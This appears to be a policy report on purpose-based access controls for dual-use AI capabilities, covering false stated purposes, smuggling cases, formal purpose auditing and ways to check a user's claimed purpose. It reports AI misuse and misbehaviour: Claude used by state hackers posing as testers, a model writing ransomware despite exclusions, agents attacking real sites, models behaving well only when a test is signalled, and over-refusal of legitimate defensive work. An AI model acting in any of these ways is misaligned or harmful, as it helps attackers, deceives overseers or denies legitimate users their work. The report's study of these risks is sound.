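Petitions give officials information they lack, such as what tractor owners know about repairing their tractors. But they favour people with time and lawyers. In the current DMCA round, the Copyright Office disregarded one company's petition on medical devices because it consisted of two brief sentences, while the device makers who opposed that exemption could afford sworn statements from their executives.

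Expiry dates make somebody reconsider old decisions, but they can also end a useful permission by accident. In 2021 the Register supported an exemption that let disabled people play video games with alternative controllers, and urged Congress to make it permanent. Nobody petitioned to renew it in the next round, so it lapsed in 2024 even though nobody had opposed it. A safer design would keep an exemption until somebody objects. Expiry suits emergency bans better, because the authority that imposed the ban has to present evidence to renew it.

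A compulsory review is milder, since the rule stays in force whatever the reviewers find. The Psychoactive Substances Act required one within 30 months. LawAI warns that American agencies often treat such reviews as a formality, though it thinks well-run ones are useful.

Supervised trials can replace guesses about p and H with evidence. In Utah's test of Doctronic's prescription system, doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system worked alone. Anthropic similarly gave Mythos Preview to selected companies before opening applications more widely.

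The more harm a misuse could do, the larger the trial has to be. If none of n users misuses a capability, a common statistical rule gives about 95% confidence that the true share of misusers is below 3/n. For the voice model, with its threshold of 9%, a trial with 33 honest users would be enough. For the virus advice, with a threshold of 0.01%, it would take about 30,000. Both figures assume that the company notices every misuse and that trial users resemble later ones, but people who agree to supervision are probably more honest than average. A trial can therefore support a permissive default for moderate harms, but it can do little to show that a potentially catastrophic use is safe.

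Emergency bans are mainly useful where the default is permission. Since 2011 British ministers have been able to ban a drug for up to a year while their advisers study it. The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 made these temporary bans less attractive for drugs that circulate in prisons, because a temporary ban removes a drug from the Act's offence of possession in custody.

American export officials have also acted quickly. After they restricted Nvidia's best AI chips in October 2022, the company designed slightly weaker versions for China. A new rule in October 2023 covered those too, though Nvidia had already had about a year to sell them. By LawAI's account, the rule took effect within a week because the government waived the usual waiting period.

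A government can act faster against a model that runs on its developer's computers, as one did with Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June 2026. If people had downloaded the weights, officials could not have recovered the copies.

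## How do people pass off a forbidden purpose as a permitted one?

Even an up-to-date list depends on people describing their uses accurately. Relabelling means describing a use falsely or misleadingly so that it falls under a permitted purpose or outside a prohibition. A thief who wants an exploit could get one from a programme for hired security testers in four ways:

- **False statement at the start:** he says he is a tester.
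- **True purpose later abandoned:** he is a tester, but after the job he uses the exploit against somebody else.
- **Purpose broad enough to cover anything:** he asks for access for "security research" and can defend almost any request under that heading.
- **Qualified front:** an approved firm gets the exploit and passes it to him.

An identity check when he applies might expose the false statement, but not the other three methods.

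### False statements at the start

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The operators had posed as employees of a legitimate cybersecurity firm doing defensive testing. They broke into a few of the targets, and Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, and over the next ten days it closed the accounts and warned the affected organisations.

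A false claim of a permitted purpose is very easy to make if nobody has to sign it or produce a document. Anthropic's current checks on testing firms would stop many criminals from making one, but an intelligence service could probably set up a firm that passed them.

Chip smugglers have to lie to several people in writing. Alan Hao Hsu ran Hao Global, a Texas business that Click2Houston (2025) describes as a shell company. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified the shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the scheme. Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025,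 and he faced up to ten years in prison.

Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company. They allege that buyers working with him said the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries where exports needed no licence. They also allege that workers in American warehouses then replaced the Nvidia labels with those of "Sandkyan", a company that did not exist, and that the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts.

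### How academic data reached Cambridge Analytica

The best-known case of an abandoned purpose began with a Facebook app belonging to a University of Cambridge research laboratory run by Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer. Most of the details come from the US Federal Trade Commission's complaint *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019).

Cambridge Analytica planned to sell voter profiling to American political campaigns. Its managers had learned that other Cambridge University researchers could predict people's personalities from the pages they liked on Facebook. In early 2014, the company's British affiliate, SCL Elections, approached Kogan about turning this research into a business.

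His existing app was valuable because of its age. Facebook had let apps collect data on users' friends as well as the users. In April 2014 it announced that new apps could no longer collect friends' data, but it gave existing apps another year.

In May Kogan set up a company, Global Science Research, and in June it signed a contract with SCL. The company would collect Facebook profiles in 11 US states, give each person a personality score and match the scores to voter records. Kogan then converted the laboratory's app for this work. Cambridge Analytica and SCL rewrote the app's terms of use and paid all the costs, more than $500,000. According to Facebook, the app was still billed as "a research app used by psychologists".

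A survey company recruited Americans to answer questions through the app for a few dollars each. At first, half of them refused to share their Facebook data. The organisers then promised that the app would "NOT download your name or any other identifiable information", but it collected each person's Facebook user ID, which leads directly to their profile.

Between 250,000 and 270,000 people gave the app access, and through them it collected data on 50 to 65 million of their friends, who had never used it. A second contract in January 2015 covered the other 39 states, and in April Kogan's company agreed to hand over the data it had used to train its algorithm.

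The press reported on the project in December 2015, and Facebook demanded that everyone involved delete the data. Kogan and SCL certified that they had. According to the FTC's complaint, other people or organisations still had the data, or models based on it, more than three years later.

The scheme began with a change of purpose and later added false statements, first to the users and then to Facebook. The change was not well hidden, but Facebook's chief technology officer told British members of Parliament in 2018 that the company had not read all of the app's terms. Facebook had also given permission to the app regardless of its purpose, so the app kept that permission when the purpose changed.

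Kogan and Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, settled with the FTC. Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never answered the complaint, and the FTC ruled that the company had deceived consumers. Facebook separately agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier privacy order.

### Purposes broad enough to cover anything

People may not need to lie if the permitted purpose is broad enough. Countries have banned commercial whaling since the 1980s, but the international whaling convention lets a government license its own ships to kill as many whales as it chooses "for purposes of scientific research". In 2005 Japan began a research programme in the Antarctic with an annual target of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. The meat was sold in Japan, which the convention allows.

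Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice and won in 2014, by twelve votes to four. The Court accepted that the programme involved some science. But Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales and could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, which together used data from nine whales. The judges concluded that the number of whales was out of proportion to the stated research, so the permits were not "for purposes of" research.

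The ruling came nine years after the programme began, and the following year Japan launched a smaller research hunt. In 2019 it left the whaling commission and openly resumed commercial hunting in its own waters. An AI company's customers can similarly use a term like "defensive security" to cover a forbidden purpose, unless somebody compares what they do with what the stated purpose requires.

### Approved buyers who pass access on

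In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men over servers made by Super Micro Computer, an American company. The servers contained Nvidia chips that could not legally go to China. In the alleged scheme, a company in Southeast Asia bought the servers as if for itself and passed some of them on to Chinese customers. The scheme involved about $2.5 billion worth of technology, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Servers worth $510 million went on to China, according to *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026).

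The buyer had to keep looking like the real end user after delivery. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes how the group allegedly managed this. In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises. Prosecutors say that these were non-working dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. In December, on the eve of a Commerce Department inspection, a recording captured a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers. Sun then allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while pretending to work for the buyer's law firm.

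Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the third man has not appeared in court. The company is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

A front company may need little evidence of a real business to pass as a permitted buyer. Prosecutors allege that a Tampa firm called Janford Realtor bought chips for export to China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to Fortune (2025), the group got 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China in two shipments before investigators stopped two more. Authorities say Janford never took part in a real estate transaction.

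Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) covers a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies based in the United States, some of which had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia. Such a deal could be lawful, depending on the customer and the date, but it lets a company the original seller never checked use the chips.

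Access to AI models is even easier to pass on, since nothing has to cross a border. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. It explained that attackers were combining hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An API lets other software use a model, and these resellers sell that access without the permission of the company that runs the model. Their customers don't have to give the company any purpose, true or false.

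The NCSC also found that much of the hacking software had been designed for security testing, a purpose that users abandoned too. It did not say how many attackers used resold access rather than open models, or whether any resold account came from a trusted access programme. The finding is therefore good evidence that people can get around the checks on ordinary accounts, but it provides little evidence about leaks from the vetted tiers.

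### Getting around a list of prohibitions

Under a list of prohibitions, nobody has to claim a permitted purpose, but people game these lists too. One way is to split a banned act into parts that look harmless. For instance, the decongestant pseudoephedrine can be used to make methamphetamine. Since 2006, US federal law has barred shops from selling anyone more than 3.6 grams a day, and customers from buying more than 9 grams in 30 days. Drug producers responded by recruiting groups of people who each buy a legal amount.

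Buyers must show identification, and many states link shops' records so that a pharmacist can refuse anyone who has already bought the limit elsewhere. In 2013 the US Government Accountability Office found that these systems helped shops enforce the limits but had not reduced the number of drug laboratories. An AI company that judged every request separately would have less information than the pharmacist, which is one reason to keep records of requests and review them together.

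People can also stay just outside a definition, as chemists did with new recreational drugs. Nvidia likewise designed its H20 chip to fall below the American export limits of October 2023. It legally sold $4.6 billion worth of H20 chips in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before the government required a licence.

Smuggling in the same period was probably smaller. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. At a rough price of $25,000 each, the middle estimate would come to $3.5 billion for the whole year. The H20 was a weaker chip, so the restriction still had some effect, but Nvidia could sell it openly and on its lawyers' advice.

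This suggests that a prohibition is easier to get around than a permission list, at least when it defines the banned thing by a technical specification. Getting around a permission list usually requires lying to a gatekeeper, which leaves documents and witnesses. That advantage disappears if the gatekeeper takes people's word or the permitted purpose is as broad as "research". A prohibition can avoid the H20 problem by referring to purpose, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, but then people again have a reason to lie about it.

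The evidence is far from conclusive because lawful workarounds are public, while successful lies stay secret. Lying could be much more common than the known cases suggest.

### What each countermeasure costs a liar

A signed statement lets the authorities punish the lie without proving what the liar did afterwards. Whether it deters anyone depends on the odds. Let G be the gain if the lie works, L the loss if the authorities discover it, and q the chance that they do. The lie pays on average when

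q < G / (G + L)

In February 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, which makes chip-making equipment. According to Fortune (2026), the company had illegally shipped $126 million of equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. With a penalty of twice the value of the goods and an assumed profit of 30% on the sale, cheating is profitable on average if the chance of discovery is below about 13%. Officials physically check very few exports to China after shipment. Tips and bank records raise the chance of discovery, but nobody knows whether it reaches 13%.

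Fortune counted nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over 12 months for chip technology smuggled to China, and found that the smuggling had continued. Financial penalties may still have discouraged companies with a lot to lose, but only the threat of prison is likely to worry the people behind a shell company. That threat has little effect on state hackers who never leave their own country.

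A false statement of purpose is easier to disprove when the purpose is narrow. An investigator will find "security research" hard to check, but if a tester claims to be testing a named company's payroll server in March, the investigator can telephone the client, so a liar would need the client to back up the story. Narrow purposes help only if somebody enforces the limits. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes getting approval from the early version of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program within days. The approval excluded writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, but Claude wrote some for him anyway. This is one user's experience from April 2026, before Anthropic rebuilt the programme.

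Quantity limits can restrict misuse even when nobody discovers the lie. The Cambridge Analytica project spent roughly $2 for each person who used its app. If Facebook had already stopped apps from collecting friends' data, collecting data on 50 million people at that rate would have cost about $100 million instead of half a million. Limits also help with chips, because training a large model takes thousands of them. They help much less with exploits, because a thief may need only one.

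A ban on resale does little to deter resellers unless the supplier can detect resale and the reseller has something to lose. An established testing firm could lose its access and its clients, but an anonymous reseller who loses an account can open another. Helton draws a parallel with American banks, which can be liable for what criminal customers do with their money, even if the banks deliberately ignore the signs of crime. Similar liability would give AI companies a stronger reason to look for resellers. But attackers don't need to buy resold access when a free open model is good enough for the attack.

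Audits force a liar to maintain the deception. The alleged Super Micro scheme needed fake servers and people to relabel them, and these preparations produced some of the evidence against Sun. The first audit failed because it relied on counting boxes, which was too easy to cheat. Asking to see a random sample of the servers running would have exposed dummies that did not work. Unannounced visits would also help, since the group changed the stickers the night before the inspection.

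Shared records of offenders stop a liar from moving on to the next supplier. They work poorly if they list only company names, because a new shell company costs a few hundred dollars, while a person's legal identity is much harder to replace. In 2020 the British authorities banned Nix from running companies for seven years, though this was because his firms had offered clients unethical services such as bribery stings, not because of the Facebook data. AI companies could share the verified identities of people they have expelled, but a mistaken entry would then shut an honest user out of every company's programme.

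## What does it mean to act for a purpose, and can an observer prove it?

The International Court of Justice ruled against Japan's research whaling by comparing the hunt with what the stated research would have required, so the judges didn't need to know what Japanese officials were thinking. In 2011, the computer scientists Tschantz, Datta and Wing proposed a mathematical theory of this kind of comparison in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*. They developed it further a year later in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*.

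The goal was software that could audit both "only-for" and "not-for" privacy rules. Bank of America had an only-for rule that let employees look at customer information "for business purposes only", and HIPAA's permitted uses work the same way. Yahoo had a not-for rule, a promise not to use the content of emails for marketing. Under either kind of rule, the auditor has to work out the purpose of an action.

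### Databases with purpose labels

Earlier systems mostly did not address that question. In one design, each database record and each job is labelled with its permitted purposes. A doctor whose job has the label "treatment" can open any record with the same label. This keeps out the accounts department, but it doesn't stop the doctor from opening a neighbour's record out of curiosity.

Jafari, Safavi-Naini and Sheppard, in *Enforcing Purpose of Use via Workflows*, instead attached purposes to workflows, the series of steps a task normally involves. Tschantz and colleagues object that the auditor still has to decide by intuition which workflows count as treatment. Another design, the "Hippocratic database", compares each request with earlier ones that claimed the same purpose, which would catch a strange request but not a common kind of misuse. *Modelling and Enforcing Purpose in Privacy Policies*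 (2013), a University of Calgary thesis, describes the purposes in this literature as mostly "opaque labels".

### Purpose as part of a plan

In the theory, an action is for a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. The plan doesn't have to work. If a doctor orders a scan to find out why a patient is limping, the scan is for diagnosis even if it shows nothing.

Tschantz and colleagues tested this definition on 187 people recruited online. In their stories, a hospital case worker shares a patient's record with an outside specialist, under a rule that allows this only for treatment. When the case worker had planned to treat the patient but the specialist failed, 95% said the case worker had obeyed the rule. When the plan was only to save the hospital money and the specialist happened to succeed, 71% said the case worker had broken it. The stories stated the plan,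 which may have pushed people towards this answer.

To make the definition precise, the theory uses a Markov decision process, a standard model of planning under uncertainty. It has five parts:

- a set of states, S, such as "the doctor has an X-ray he cannot read"
- a set of actions, A, such as sending the X-ray to somebody else
- transitions, t(s, a, s′), which give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
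- a reward, r(s, a), which measures how well an action in a given state serves the purpose
- a discount, γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

A plan assigns one action to every state, and the best plan has the highest expected total of discounted rewards. Let V(s) be the value of being in state s and planning perfectly from there. The value of taking action a first is then

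Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ t(s, a, s′) × V(s′)

where the sum covers every state that might come next. An action belongs to a best plan only if its Q equals V, meaning that no other action would have been better. To test a different purpose, the auditor changes the reward and keeps the rest of the model. Treatment rewards a diagnosis, for example, while profit rewards a fee.

### Why an action need not be necessary

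An action can be for a purpose even if the purpose doesn't require it. Suppose a doctor can reach a diagnosis either by taking an MRI scan or by consulting a specialist. Neither is necessary, because the other would do, but whichever one the doctor picks is clearly for diagnosis.

The theory therefore requires only that the action not be redundant, an idea from the philosopher J. L. Mackie's work on causation. An action is redundant if the other steps, unchanged, would have served the purpose just as well without it. If an X-ray plainly shows a fracture, sending it to a specialist is redundant unless a second opinion would improve the diagnosis.

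The discount penalizes a pointless step before the diagnosis, because that step delays the reward, but not one afterwards. If a doctor sends the record away after making the diagnosis, the total reward stays the same. Tschantz and colleagues therefore add an action called Stop, worth zero, and reject any plan that continues when stopping would do as well.

### The doctor who refers patients to himself

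Their main example is a hospital doctor who also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays for bone damage. The hospital allows referrals only for treatment. The doctor can read 90% of X-rays himself, and his practice reaches a diagnosis for 80% of the rest. A diagnosis is worth 12 for the purpose of treatment. The example doesn't specify a discount factor, so this report uses 0.9.

If he can read the X-ray, an immediate diagnosis is worth 12. Sending the X-ray to his practice first would reduce that to 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. No best plan for treatment includes sending it there first, so he has broken the rule.

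If he can't read it, sending it to his practice is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64, which is better than giving up. If an outside specialist costs the same and succeeds 90% of the time, that referral is worth 9.72, so a doctor planning only for treatment would never choose his own practice. But if the specialist succeeds 80% of the time, as the practice does, both referrals are worth 8.64 and either could be part of a best plan.

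Suppose the doctor earns 9 from each referral to his own practice and nothing from the others. In the tied case, choosing his practice is best for both treatment and profit. The auditor can't tell which purpose he had in mind, so the doctor has what Tschantz and colleagues call "tenable deniability".

They go further and claim that exactly the same plan can be best for both purposes. This isn't quite right, even using their own numbers, because a doctor who cared only about money would also refer the X-rays he could read himself. But a log of one referral doesn't show what he would have done with a different X-ray.

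### What the audit can prove

The auditing algorithm needs a model of the setting, with a reward for one purpose, and a log of what the person did. It works as follows:

1. Check that the logged behaviour is possible in the model.
2. Calculate V, the best achievable value, for every state.
3. Calculate Q for each logged action. If Q is lower than V, return "true", because a better action was available.
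4. If Q is zero or less and the action is not Stop, return "true", because the action was redundant.
5. If every action passes, return "false".

"True" means that the behaviour fits no best plan for the purpose. Whether this counts for or against the doctor depends on the rule.

| Result | "Only for treatment", tested against treatment | "Not for profit", tested against profit |
|---|---|---|
| Fits no best plan | He broke the rule | He obeyed the rule |
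| Fits a best plan | Undecided | Undecided |

An auditor can use a log to prove that an only-for rule was broken, but not that it was followed, because a forbidden purpose might have led to the same actions. Under a not-for rule, the auditor can prove compliance but not a violation, because the actions might have had an innocent purpose. If an only-for rule lists several purposes, the auditor has to check the actions against each one and can prove a violation only if they fit none of them.

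This makes permitted-purpose regimes easier to enforce than prohibitions that depend on purpose, unless the permitted purpose is as broad as "research". To enforce not-for rules, Tschantz and colleagues suggest investigating only behaviour that fits the forbidden purpose and no permitted one, which in effect requires a list of permitted purposes.

Courts can convict people without this kind of proof. If the doctor faced fifty ties and chose his own practice every time, a jury might well infer that money influenced him, even though each referral is consistent with a best treatment plan.

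### Mixed motives, bad plans and missing facts

The algorithm tests one purpose at a time, but most people have several. Tschantz and colleagues describe a man from Philadelphia who has a business meeting in New York and an invitation to lecture at a conference in Washington. He would drive to either one alone, but can attend both only by flying. Without the lecture he would have driven to New York, which wrongly makes it seem that his flight there is partly for the lecture and that perhaps the conference should help pay for it. They leave this problem unsolved.

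Mixed motives can also make the algorithm give the wrong answer. A doctor who cared only about his fee would have no reason to make a diagnosis once he had been paid. If the log includes the diagnosis, a strict test of the rule against acting for profit returns "true" and clears him, though he may have made the referral for the money. The auditor would have to leave the diagnosis out of the log to avoid this.

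People also make decisions in stages. Suppose Yahoo, which had promised not to contact children for marketing, renames its games site because the new name will sell better, then tells all the site's users, including children, about the change. Tschantz and colleagues count the message as customer service, because the company was no longer thinking about marketing when it decided to send the message. That seems generous, since a company could deliberately split a marketing plan into two decisions.

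The theory also assumes that people find the best plan. An honest doctor who overlooks the better specialist will look guilty under an only-for rule, and a greedy doctor who misses the most profitable option will look innocent under a not-for rule. So the two firm results in the table depend on how well the doctor plans.

They also depend on the auditor's model. The outside specialist might have had a three-week waiting list that the doctor knew about and the auditor didn't. A complete model also quickly becomes enormous. In one experiment, Tschantz and colleagues modelled a doctor who remembered only the last three actions. The model had 16,250 states, and a single audit took 4 to 70 minutes on a laptop of the time.

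In *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011), Fabbri and LeFevre searched a University of Michigan hospital database for facts, such as an appointment, that connected each employee with the patient whose record they had opened. They could explain over 94% of about 4.5 million accesses, which would leave up to 270,000 to review. But an appointment shows only that a doctor had a possible reason to look. They also accepted an earlier access by the same person as an explanation, so snooping in a record once could help to excuse doing it again.

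None of this helps against a liar who does exactly what an honest person would do. Tschantz and colleagues think this matters little, because the liar is "still doing the right things even if for the wrong reasons". That is fair in the tied case, where the patient gets an equally good diagnosis, but it's much less reassuring when a thief at an approved security testing firm asks an AI model for an exploit, because he does the harm later, where the AI company can't see it.

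### Changing the rules or the setting

If an organisation can't tell from a log why someone acted, it can try to remove the temptation to act for the wrong purpose. Tschantz and colleagues say their results justify rules against conflicts of interest, even when those rules are inefficient. A hospital could ban doctors from referring patients to their own practices, or require a second opinion. Nobody would then have to prove why a doctor made a referral, though some patients will lose access to the practice that was best for them.

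The theory can also help an organisation write such rules. In another experiment, a doctor could either read a patient's record or study the medical literature, which would help every patient. When the chance of seeing a typical patient was 1 in 10,000, reading the record made sense only if it improved treatment about 9,700 times as much as studying did. A hospital could adopt a simple rule that doctors should not open the records of patients they are unlikely to see.

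Tschantz, Datta and Wing add two more options in *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, a 2013 extension of the theory. The auditor can require people to state their purpose and then check whether their actions match it. Or the organisation can ensure that only one plan is best. In the tied case, the hospital could pay doctors slightly more for using the outside specialist, and a doctor who still chose his own practice would need a good explanation.

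### Testing what an AI agent is trying to do

The 2013 extension includes "artificially intelligent" computers among the agents an auditor might examine. An auditor can often rerun an AI agent's decision with one detail changed, which is difficult to do with a doctor's.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, base a definition of intention on such changes. An agent intends an outcome if a different action would become just as good for the agent once it guaranteed the same outcome. Suppose the doctor prefers to refer patients to his own practice, and the hospital promises him the same fee for either referral. If he no longer cares which he makes, he was making the referrals for the fee. The full definition also covers mixed motives, such as when a woman gives to charity to help people and to get a tax deduction, and neither reason alone would have persuaded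 her.

Ward and colleagues show how to apply the test to language models and to agents that learn from rewards. But an observer can reliably infer an agent's intentions from its behaviour only if the agent responds optimally to every change, which real systems often don't.

An agent may also notice that somebody is testing it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that a finite number of behavioural tests then cannot identify a model's aim. He trained a small Llama model to comply whenever a prompt openly signalled a test, and its behaviour changed when the signal was only implied. The doctor could likewise behave well only while the auditor was in the building.

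Other researchers leave motives aside and limit what the agent can do. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that turns each user request into a short-lived certificate, which allows only the tools the request justifies. For example, an agent with permission to send emails could not send one while summarising a contract. The certificate does not prove that whoever uses the summary will do so for an acceptable purpose.

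A purpose rule works best when someone can write the purpose as a list of operations. *Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets* (2026) uses the example of a digital key that can pay one merchant up to a fixed amount before a deadline. If that is all the issuer meant to allow, the rule matches the purpose exactly. "Only for treatment" is much harder to write this way, so a hospital's list of operations will probably allow some uses the hospital didn't intend and block some it did.

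## How could a model check a stated purpose?

A security tester who asks an AI model for a working exploit can say that the target's owner has agreed to the test, but a thief can say the same. An auditor can study a doctor's log afterwards, but an AI company has to decide whether to provide the exploit before the user has done anything with it. The company therefore needs evidence that testers can supply more easily than thieves can.

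### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Suppose 1% of the people who ask for an exploit are thieves and the rest are testers. If half of each group say they have the owner's permission, 1% of the people who say so are still thieves, so the company can't use the claim to tell thieves from testers.

Now suppose half of the testers hold a professional credential, and 1% of the thieves have managed to get one. Among 100,000 people, 49,500 testers and 10 thieves hold it, so thieves make up about 0.02% of the holders. The general rule is

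new odds = old odds × (share of malicious users with the evidence ÷ share of honest users with it)

Here the old odds are 1 to 99 and the ratio is 1/50, so the new odds are 1 to 4,950. A claim that both groups make equally often has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. If thieves claim permission five times as often as testers do, the claim raises the chance that the user is a thief from 1% to nearly 5%.

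Among people without the credential, the share of thieves rises to about 2%, but the other 98% are still honest.

Whether 0.02% is low enough depends on the possible harm. It is far below the 9% threshold worked out earlier for the voice model, but twice the 0.01% threshold for advice on altering a virus. A company can add another check and multiply by its ratio, but only if the two checks are independent. A company registration and a reference letter are not independent if the same front company supplied both.

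A credential shows who someone is, and only indirectly why they ask. It is useful because most certified testers want exploits for tests.

### From the user's word to human review

| Check | What it can show | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's words | What the user claims, and occasionally an openly harmful aim | A lie |
| Fit with the conversation | That the story is consistent | A user who prepares a consistent story |
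| Identity and employer | Who will have to answer for misuse | A stolen account, a front company or a dishonest employee |
| Authority over the target | That the user controls the system or has the owner's consent | A forged letter, or an intruder who already controls the system |
| Behaviour over time | That past use has matched the purpose | Patience, or several accounts |
| Human review | That a person found the whole story credible | A good liar, or a reviewer with too little time |

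**The user's words.** Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, gave three leading models two requests that differed only in their introduction. Both asked for the same actions, including copying files that seemed to hold passwords and deleting the logs. The models refused one request and complied with the other. Even an innocent change of wording can matter. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, put dual-use questions to 20 models in five wordings each. All five answers were safe for only 53% of the questions, and only some were safe for another 25%.

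A model can check whether a stated purpose fits the rest of the conversation. A request for an exploit makes more sense after an hour of work on a test report than after a complaint about a former boss. But models don't always use the conversation this way. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) sent 50 ambiguous security requests to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models complied fully 75% of the time when the request came alone. That fell to 58% after an invented history in which the assistant had already refused the request, and rose to 81% after one in which it had agreed. Neither history contained any new facts about the user, so the models were following precedent. In a smaller test, even earlier agreement to an unrelated task led to more compliance than an earlier refusal did.

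The trusted access programmes described earlier rely heavily on checking a user's identity and employer. The main benefit of this check may be deterrence, since a tester who has shown a passport has more to lose from misusing the model than an anonymous user does.

**Authority over the target.** *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) points out that documents are easy to forge, so a letter from the system's owner is weak evidence. An AI company could instead ask the user to place a random code on the server, which an outsider could do only by first breaking in. Organisations that issue website certificates already use this method to check that an applicant controls a domain. It works best when an AI agent runs the security test itself and can stay on the server it checked, because a user who is given an exploit can use it on any other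 server with the same flaw.

Jones and colleagues want agents to inspect the target before deciding, for example by looking at its certificates and the content of its pages. They tested eight models on vulnerable pages blended into real websites from government, healthcare, power and transport. The agent inspected the site and then refused in only 18 of 800 runs. Six of the eight models refused at most 5% of the time, and many recognised that the site was real and carried on. When asked why, they mostly cited the permission and limits described in the prompt.

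The researchers propose that agents always refuse to attack systems in those four fields and always help with obvious practice targets. That would stop a hospital from using an agent to test its own network, which seems a serious drawback. Most security work falls between the two groups, and there the agent still has to find out whether the user has permission. An agent that inspects a server can learn that it belongs to a bank, but not whether the bank hired the user.

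**Behaviour over time.** Irregular suggests giving users provisional access and reviewing what they do with it. A new user who immediately wants advanced exploits deserves more attention than one with a long record of defensive work. Behaviour is evidence of motive, but not proof. Suppose 1% of users are thieves, the rest are testers, and monitoring flags 90% of the thieves and 1% of the testers. Slightly more than half of the flagged accounts would then belong to testers. It would be reasonable to look into those accounts, but not to close them all automatically.

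**Human review.** A person can call the client, ask an awkward question and notice that the answer makes no sense. But a service that handles 100 million requests a day would need about 2,000 reviewers working eight-hour days to spend ten minutes on one in every thousand. Companies can more easily afford to review applications and flagged accounts than individual requests.

### Credentials that hide the user's name

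An identity check can leave an AI company with a record of who asked about what. Cryptographers have worked since the 1980s on credentials that avoid this. A professional body checks a tester once and issues a digitally signed credential. The tester's device then proves mathematically to the AI company that it holds a valid credential from that body, without revealing the tester's name. In a well-designed system, the professional body and the AI company can't work out who made the request even if they compare records.

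In the calculation above, an anonymous credential is as good as a named one if the same people can get it. But anonymity may change who can get it, because a tester nobody can trace risks less by lending it to a thief. And if a company can't tell that two requests came from the same person, it can't monitor that person's behaviour over time.

A compromise is to give each tester a different fixed pseudonym at each company. Each company can then track an account, limit its requests and close it. The companies couldn't combine their records, but they also couldn't warn each other about someone they had expelled. The professional body could reveal a name under a court order, but testers would then have to trust that body. Pseudonyms also don't hide what testers type, and a prompt that mentions the client and the project may still identify its author.

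### When claiming permission makes a refusal more likely

The best-known evidence on stated permission comes from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026). The study tested three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) on 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which American student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were therefore legitimate.

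The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The rate also varied by task, from zero for reading logs to 34.3% for analysing malware and 43.8% for making systems more secure. The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the others.

The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students stated their authorisation, compared with 11.6% of prompts without such a statement. They refused 50% of prompts that contained both a statement of authorisation and an attack-related word. When Campbell and colleagues had prompts rewritten to remove the statement, the refusal rate on those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

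The rewriting is their best evidence that the statement itself caused some of the refusals, but it isn't conclusive. They describe rephrasing prompts that a model had refused. Models often answer differently on a second attempt, so some of those prompts might have been answered without any changes. In their published example, the new version also changed words outside the statement.

The labels are also rough. Software labelled a prompt as claiming authorisation if it contained any phrase from a short list that included "our network" and "competition" as well as "authorized". It identified refusals by set phrases too. In a sample of 200 answers, it counted 50% as refusals while human judges counted 35%, so the true refusal rates are probably lower than the published ones.

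Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to associate claims of permission with attackers, who often make them falsely. In the formula, the models may have given the claim a ratio above 1. That could be sensible on the open internet, but it was wrong in this competition, where nobody was malicious. The researchers rightly think models should be able to take authorisation into account, but a model that can't check a typed claim of authorisation should usually give it little weight in either direction.

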